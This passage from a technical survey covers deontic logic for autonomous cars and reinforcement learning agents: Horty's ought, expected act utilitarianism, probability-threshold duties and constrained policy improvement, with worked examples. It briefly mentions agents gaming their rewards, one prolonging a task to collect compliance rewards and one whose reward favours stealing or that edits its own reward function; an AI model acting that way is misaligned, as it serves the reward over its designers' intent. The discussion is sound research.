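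They also tested whether α may drive assertively. RSS is meant to allow this, since a car that waited for a perfect gap would hold up traffic. The 2020 paper made it a duty not to insist on waiting, and the 2021 paper made it a permission. Let W be "α stays out until it has been given way". The results at the entry were:

| | Original automaton | Modified automaton | Modified, with other weights |
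|---|---|---|---|
| α ought to see to it that there is no collision next | no | yes | no |
| α may refrain from seeing to it that W | yes | no | yes |
| α may see to it that W is false | no | no | yes |

The "yes" in the first column is trivial, because all runs of the original automaton from this state satisfy W, so no agent can deliberatively see to it. The other weights, in the last column, make refusing to yield optimal, so α is permitted to push in and no longer has a duty to avoid a collision. Other choices of weights cause problems elsewhere. For example, if careful cruising is the only optimal action on the highway, the ambulance can lose its permission to leave early.

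This is a good use of the method, because a designer who adjusts one weight can see which duties and permissions change. But the duty at the entry also depends on the assumption that β never hits a car that yields, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built into the automaton by deleting transitions. On a real road, β might hit a yielding car. Writing the assumption into the duty, as in R → ¬H, would leave the possible collisions in the model and make it clear what the car is relying on.

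### Which duties carry over

A controller makes one choice after another, so its designers also need to know what happens to a duty at the next moment. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention someone who ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow. If she doesn't go today, it seems that tomorrow she ought to go.

A natural general principle is that if α now ought to see to it that A holds at the next moment, then at the next moment it ought to see to it that A:

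⊙[α cstit: XA] → X⊙[α cstit: A].

This is invalid. Suppose α ought to be in the exit lane at the next moment, but it stays in the fast lane. At the next moment it is settled that α is not in the exit lane, so it can't have a duty to be there. A duty can also disappear while α could still fulfil it, because the values may favour something else once α has made a bad choice.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add the condition that α acts optimally. Let a* be true when α's present action is optimal. The following principle is valid:

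(⊙[α cstit: XA] ∧ a*) → X⊙[α cstit: A].

But it is nearly trivial, as its proof shows:

1. α ought to see to it that XA, so every optimal action guarantees XA. α performs one of them.
2. Every history through the next moment lies in this action, because there is no choice between undivided histories.
3. So at the next moment A is true on every history, which means that it is settled.
4. An agent ought to see to whatever is settled, so α ought to see to it that A.

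By the time α has the new duty, α can no longer violate it. It is the same kind of duty as the farmer's duty to see to it that last year's harvest was poor, and it disappears if the deliberative ought replaces the Chellas ought.

The case of the sick relative is more interesting because she has still not had her visit. The corresponding principle is that if α ought to see to A now or B next, rules out A now, and can still see to B next, then at the next moment it ought to see to B. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove this without assuming that α acts optimally. But their proof in effect assumes that the duty carries over, because it covers only models in which all of α's optimal actions at the next moment guarantee B whenever α has ruled out A and can still see to B at that moment.

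Horty's values can still produce sensible duties after a mistake, but in a different way. In an example from the 2020 paper, α is driving behind a slower car and can overtake only by using the opposite lane. Every history on which it stays behind is better than every history on which it overtakes, so it ought to stay behind. If it overtakes anyway, the best remaining histories are those on which it gets back into its lane, so it then ought to do that, even without a separate rule for cars that have wrongly overtaken.

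The same calculation also produces incidental duties, like the duty to pass the lighthouse on the coast road. If staying behind always keeps the motor's energy use low, α also ought to see to it that the energy use is low.

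## 2022 to 2025: obligations of learning agents

A designer who adjusts the weights of a car's controller can see which duties change, but this is harder when the controller has learned its own behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer sets the rewards but may not foresee the resulting behaviour. Abbas and his colleagues therefore adapted Horty's definition to learning agents.

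The standard model of such an agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for entering each state. A policy chooses an action for every state. The best policies have the highest expected discounted reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ.

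Suppose a robot can try to reach its goal by crossing a ledge, where it may fall into a pit, or by climbing a ramp, where it may slide back to the start. Reaching the goal is worth 10 and everything else is worth 0.

| | Reaches the goal | Falls into the pit | Back at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the ledge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Climb the ramp | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Crossing has an expected reward of 8γ. Climbing and trying again after every slide has an expected reward of 5γ/(1 − γ/2). With γ = 0.9 these are 7.2 and about 8.2, so the best policy is to climb. With γ = 0.5 they are 4 and about 3.3, so the best policy is to cross.

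### From decision process to stit tree

The corresponding tree begins at a moment m₀, when the robot is at the start. Crossing contains two histories, one ending at the goal and one in the pit. Climbing contains a history that reaches the goal at once and every history through a later moment m₁, when the robot has slid back to the start and has the same two options. Each further slide adds another moment, so the tree is infinite even though there are only three states.

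This correspondence is well known in game theory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a game theorist would see a one-player tree with chance moves where a reinforcement learning researcher sees an MDP. Crossing at m₀ and crossing at m₁ are different actions in a stit tree but the same action in the MDP. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) therefore suggests labelling both with Horty and Pacuit's action types.

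In 2022 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, introduced a logic for such trees, called expected act utilitarianism (EAU). The value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards, and each action has a quality:

1. If no later choice makes a difference, the quality of an action is the average value of its histories, weighted by their probabilities.
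2. Otherwise, take the quality of the best action at each moment the action may lead to, and average these by the probability of reaching each moment.

An action is optimal if no other available action has a higher quality. The new ought, written ⊙ᴱ, otherwise keeps Horty's clause, under which α ought to see to whatever all its optimal actions guarantee.

Like Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's doxastic ought, this ought ranks actions by expected value, but its probabilities describe the environment rather than the agent's beliefs. Other agents are also part of the environment, so there are no background states.

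The optimal actions in the tree are exactly those that maximise reward in the MDP. All histories through a moment share the same past, so earlier rewards add the same amount to each. The comparison depends only on the expected discounted reward from that moment on, which reinforcement learning algorithms also try to maximise. The robot therefore ought to climb if γ = 0.9 and cross if γ = 0.5.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that EAU keeps the main principles of the dominance ought, including the absence of conflicts within and between agents. They write "ought implies can" as ⊙ᴱ[α cstit: A] → [α cstit: A], which would mean that the agent does everything it ought to do, but they prove only the usual principle, that some available action guarantees A.

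### Duties with a probability threshold

The highway controller had no duty to avoid collisions, because no action of the car's guaranteed that none would happen. EAU gets round this by putting a probability into the content of the duty. It describes outcomes in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a standard language for bounds on how likely something is. Let g be "α is at the goal" and p "α is in the pit". Then

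⊙ᴱ[α cstit: P≥0.5(¬p until g)]

means that α ought to see to it that, with probability at least 0.5, it reaches the goal without falling into the pit. The robot has this duty whether γ is 0.9 or 0.5, because even crossing the ledge succeeds with probability 0.8.

This also helps with McNamara's example of a driver who had no duty to arrive because another motorist could always kill her. Driving cannot guarantee that she arrives, but it may guarantee a 99.99% probability that she does. She can have a duty to guarantee that probability, because she can control it.

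Makarova and Abbas explain why a threshold might be 0.5 rather than 0.51 by saying that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of a system's parts and from a broader argument about what is acceptable in its intended use. Thresholds also have the problem that they weaken when duties combine. If α ought to make each of two results at least 90% likely, it follows only that α ought to make both together at least 80% likely. With ten such duties, nothing follows about the chance that all ten results occur.

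In the 2022 logic, an action must secure the stated probability whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the robot ought to climb. But it might slide back and then cross the ledge, so climbing once guarantees success only with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, even though a robot that always climbs will reach the goal with probability 1. The 2024 paper, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives a more natural result. It uses a probabilistic version of Horty's strategic ought, in which the whole optimal policy has to secure the probability, so the robot ought to see to it that it reaches the goal with probability 1.

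### What does a trained agent have a duty to do?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a program that checks a single duty much as their program for cars did, but the new one passes the formula to PRISM, an existing tool that can handle probabilities.

A designer also needs to find duties she never thought to check. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a nurse robot ought to help a patient, as intended, but also ought to see to it that it sometimes speeds away afterwards. Listing all of an agent's duties is impractical because even short formulas can yield more than 100,000 duties, most of them trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead had a program learn which duties a particular designer finds interesting.

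They tested it on a small grid with a start, a goal, walls and a cliff. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Four computer science graduate students scored ten randomly chosen duties on a scale from 0 to 100, then one more in each of 20 rounds while the program learned. In the final test, they gave an average of 66 to the duties the program had selected and 13 to random ones. The test was small, and the grid had no ethical content, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge.

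The individual results are more informative than the averages. One randomly chosen duty concerned a wall square, which the agent could never enter. One student found it interesting that the agent had a duty to reach square 15 with probability at least 0.6. Square 15 is neither the goal nor the cliff, but the agent tends to pass through it on the best route. This duty is like the one to pass the lighthouse on the coast road. It helps predict where the agent will go, but it would be odd to blame the agent for missing the square.

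### Changing a policy to meet a duty

The 2024 paper offers two algorithms. One checks whether a learning agent has the strategic obligations its designer intended. The other modifies a reference policy that fails to meet an obligation until the policy meets it. The paper illustrates both on toy grid worlds and on MDPs that approximate the decisions of a neural network. These approximations matter in practice because a neural network does not come with the list of states and probabilities that a model checker needs.

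Suppose γ = 0.5, so the robot has learned to cross the ledge, and its designer requires it to reach the goal with probability at least 0.9. Changing the policy to climbing satisfies the requirement and lowers the expected reward from 4 to about 3.3. The designer could also have changed the reward, since a penalty of more than about 6.7 for falling into the pit would make climbing the best policy. But the designer could not tell from the penalty alone what level of safety it achieves, and would have to recalculate it if the ledge became more slippery. Stating the requirement as a formula makes the trade-off easier to see.

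### Maximising reward under a constraint

Meeting a requirement is easy if nothing else matters, since a robot that never moves will not fall into a pit. Makarova and Abbas look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy a given PCTL formula. The reward represents the agent's mission and the formula represents the norms it must respect. For a threshold λ, their algorithm works as follows:

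1. Start with any policy that satisfies the formula.
2. For every state, compute the expected reward and the probability of success under the current policy, where success means reaching the goal in the permitted way.
3. Go to a state and compute, for each available action, the probability of success if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards.
4. Keep only the actions for which this probability is at least λ. If success is impossible from this state anyway, keep them all.
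5. Find the action with the highest expected reward among those kept, and switch to it if this raises the reward.
6. Move on to the next state, and stop when a complete round changes nothing.

They prove that this procedure ends in a local optimum, which is a policy that satisfies the formula and that no change at a single state can improve without violating it. The proof has four steps:

1. The starting policy satisfies the formula, and step 4 of the algorithm keeps only actions that preserve this.
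2. Every change raises the expected reward from at least one state and never lowers it from another.
3. No policy can therefore recur. There are finitely many policies, so the procedure stops.
4. When it stops, no permitted change at any state raises the reward.

A local optimum may be far from the best policy. Suppose a delivery robot comes to a bridge and then to a tunnel, and can use or bypass each. It earns 2 for using the bridge and 5 for using the tunnel, and each carries a 10% risk of a breakdown that ends the trip. The formula requires it to complete the trip with probability at least 0.85. Ignoring discounts, there are four policies:

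| Policy | Expected reward | Probability of completing the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass both | 0 | 1 |
| Use only the bridge | 2 | 0.9 |
| Use only the tunnel | 5 | 0.9 |
| Use both | 6.5 | 0.81 |

If the robot starts by using only the bridge, it cannot improve its policy by changing one choice, because bypassing the bridge lowers the reward and adding the tunnel violates the formula. It would have to change both choices at once to reach the best permitted policy. Without a constraint, the robot could not get stuck this way, because an MDP policy that no single change improves is already the best.

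The example also reveals a gap in the first step of the proof. The algorithm tests the threshold at the state where it is considering a change, not at the start of the trip. At the tunnel, the probability of completing the trip is 0.9, so the algorithm lets the robot use the tunnel. From the start, the probability is now only 0.81. When the algorithm returns to the bridge, using the bridge no longer passes the test, but bypassing it would lower the reward from 6.5 to 5, so the algorithm makes no change and stops at a policy that violates the formula. A simple repair is to recompute the probability from the start after each proposed change and reject the change if the probability is below λ. With this test, the rest of the proof works.

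The algorithm is also limited to policies that always take the same action in the same state. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, point out that satisfying PCTL formulas may require memory and randomness. Randomness can also increase the reward. If the delivery robot always uses the tunnel and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to use the bridge, it completes the trip with probability 0.855 and earns 5.75 on average, more than the best permitted policy in the table. Ohlmann and colleagues report that even deciding whether a fixed policy can satisfy a given PCTL formula is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does this quickly in every case.

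### The tests

Makarova and Abbas tried their algorithm on a four-state MDP and a six-state MDP representing a robot on a grid. They found the best permitted policy by listing all the policies, then compared it with the algorithm's result.

| MDP | Requirement | Best reward | Result of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | reach s₃ with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | best policy |
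| Four states | reach s₂ before s₃ with probability at least 0.56 | 69.98 | best policy |
| Six states | reach s₂ with probability at least 0.3 | 78.71 | local optimum, 26.03 |
| Six states | reach a goal without meeting a hazard, with probability at least 0.85 | 168.42 | local optimum |

In the third case, the algorithm found a policy with a third of the best policy's reward. The starting policy went south at s₁ and east at s₄, for a reward of 14.64. Going east at s₁ raised this to 26.03, and the algorithm found no further improvement. The best policy goes south at s₁ and west at s₄. Going south at s₁ is good only in combination with going west at s₄, as with α and β's two buttons.

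To escape such traps, Makarova and Abbas let the algorithm choose at random among the permitted actions with some probability ε, even if this lowers the reward. In the fourth case, with 100 runs for each value of ε, it did best at ε = 0.4, finding the best policy in 42 runs. It stayed in local optima when ε was too low and failed to settle when ε was too high. It would be certain to find the best policy given unlimited time, but they concede that this is little better than trying everything.

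Exact methods exist for related problems. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) handles requirements in linear temporal logic, which describes single courses of events. Its method solves for the agent's choices in all states as a single optimisation problem, so it finds an optimal deterministic policy even when a change at one state would help only in combination with a change at another.

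### Which values make a choice right?

The meaning of "ought" remains a difficulty. In EAU, an agent ought to see to whatever its reward-maximising behaviour guarantees, so a robot that maximises its reward by stealing ought to steal. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept that an agent which modifies its own reward function gives itself new obligations. They also deny that their logic is committed to any ethical theory, despite its name, and explain having an obligation as "trying to meet that obligation".

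On this reading, EAU describes an agent's aims, and there is nothing wrong with the result about the thief. Such results are even useful, because if a car's rewards lead it to endanger other people to protect its passengers, its designer and other drivers need to know. But EAU then does not capture the sense in which the car ought to protect its passengers or ought not to endanger others.

Bad values lead to bad obligations in Horty's theory too. But his values are supposed to measure how good a history is. Rewards in reinforcement learning have other purposes, and engineers may choose a discount simply because it makes the calculation converge. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 turned the robot's duty to climb into a duty to cross a dangerous ledge, although the ledge, the pit and the goal stayed the same. If the designer then repairs the policy so that the robot climbs, the robot violates its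 duty according to EAU, because its reward still favours crossing.

Makarova and Abbas distinguish two rewards. The explicit reward R represents the mission. In their example, a home care robot earns more reward the faster it reminds someone to take medicine, helps her shower and makes breakfast. The implicit reward R_d represents the norms, for instance that medicine comes after breakfast except on fasting days. Satisfying the deontic formula means maximising R_d, so nobody has to write R_d down. Among the policies that satisfy the formula, the agent chooses the one with the highest mission reward.

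The thief now has a duty not to steal, however much its mission rewards theft. This order of priority also has a philosophical precedent in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), where an agent maximises utility only among actions that satisfy its other ethical principles.

But for the answer to work, the policies that maximise R_d must be exactly those that satisfy the formula. The delivery robot shows that this may be impossible if R_d consists of rewards for single steps:

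1. Three policies satisfy the formula: bypassing both, using only the bridge, and using only the tunnel. Suppose all three maximise R_d.
2. Bypassing both and using only the tunnel differ only in what the robot does at the tunnel. Since they are equally good by R_d, using the tunnel and bypassing it are equally good once the robot is there.
3. So it also makes no difference to R_d whether a robot that has used the bridge goes on to use the tunnel.
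4. Using both is therefore as good by R_d as using only the bridge. It maximises R_d too, although it violates the formula.

Makarova and Abbas cite earlier proofs that step-by-step rewards cannot capture some requirements in linear temporal logic, and suspect that the same holds for PCTL. One could instead assign each whole history a value of 0 if the robot uses both the bridge and the tunnel, and 1 otherwise. Every policy except using both would then be optimal. But one can choose these values only after working out which policies satisfy the formula.

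They recognise the circularity. The criterion for deciding which histories have the highest deontic value is the formula that the value was supposed to explain. They admit that this seems to make a deontic utility unnecessary, which "goes against the basic premise of oughts in stit logics". Van Berkel and Lyon had already dropped utilities and marked the optimal worlds directly, and using a formula to mark the acceptable policies is much the same. The formula avoids the absurd duty to steal only because somebody has written into it that the robot must not steal.

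In 2021 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggested adjusting a controller's weights automatically until they produce the duties its designer chooses, or inferring an agent's obligations from its behaviour. Inferring them would make speeding a duty if the observed agent were a driver who habitually speeds. Scheutz and Little have an agent learn what is obligatory or permitted from demonstrations by experts, so the result depends on who counts as an expert.

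Other researchers start from explicit rules. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) observes that using rewards to instil ethics fits theories that judge actions only by their consequences. Its agent instead derives duties from rules that allow exceptions, and a ranking of the rules determines which duty prevails when duties conflict. Cignarale's 2026 logic keeps numerical values, but takes the desirability of each possible world as given and assumes that all agents agree about it.

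Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, also start with norms written by people, and attach a numerical punishment to each violation. They punish violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent rewarded for complying may prolong its task to collect more rewards. Their agents use neural networks, so the method can handle far larger problems than a six-state grid, and they test it on Pac-Man. The method also covers norms that conflict and duties that arise only after a violation. EAU rules out conflicts, and conditional obligations were left to future work.

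However, punishments put the mission and the norms back on a single scale, where a large enough reward can outweigh a violation. Earlier work had ranked the norms strictly, so no amount of compliance with a lower norm could make up for violating a higher one. Neufeld and colleagues found strict ranking too rigid for risky environments. If every useful action slightly raises the risk of violating the highest norm, the agent ignores the other norms and its mission. They therefore let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one, and the user has to decide how large an improvement justifies a given loss.
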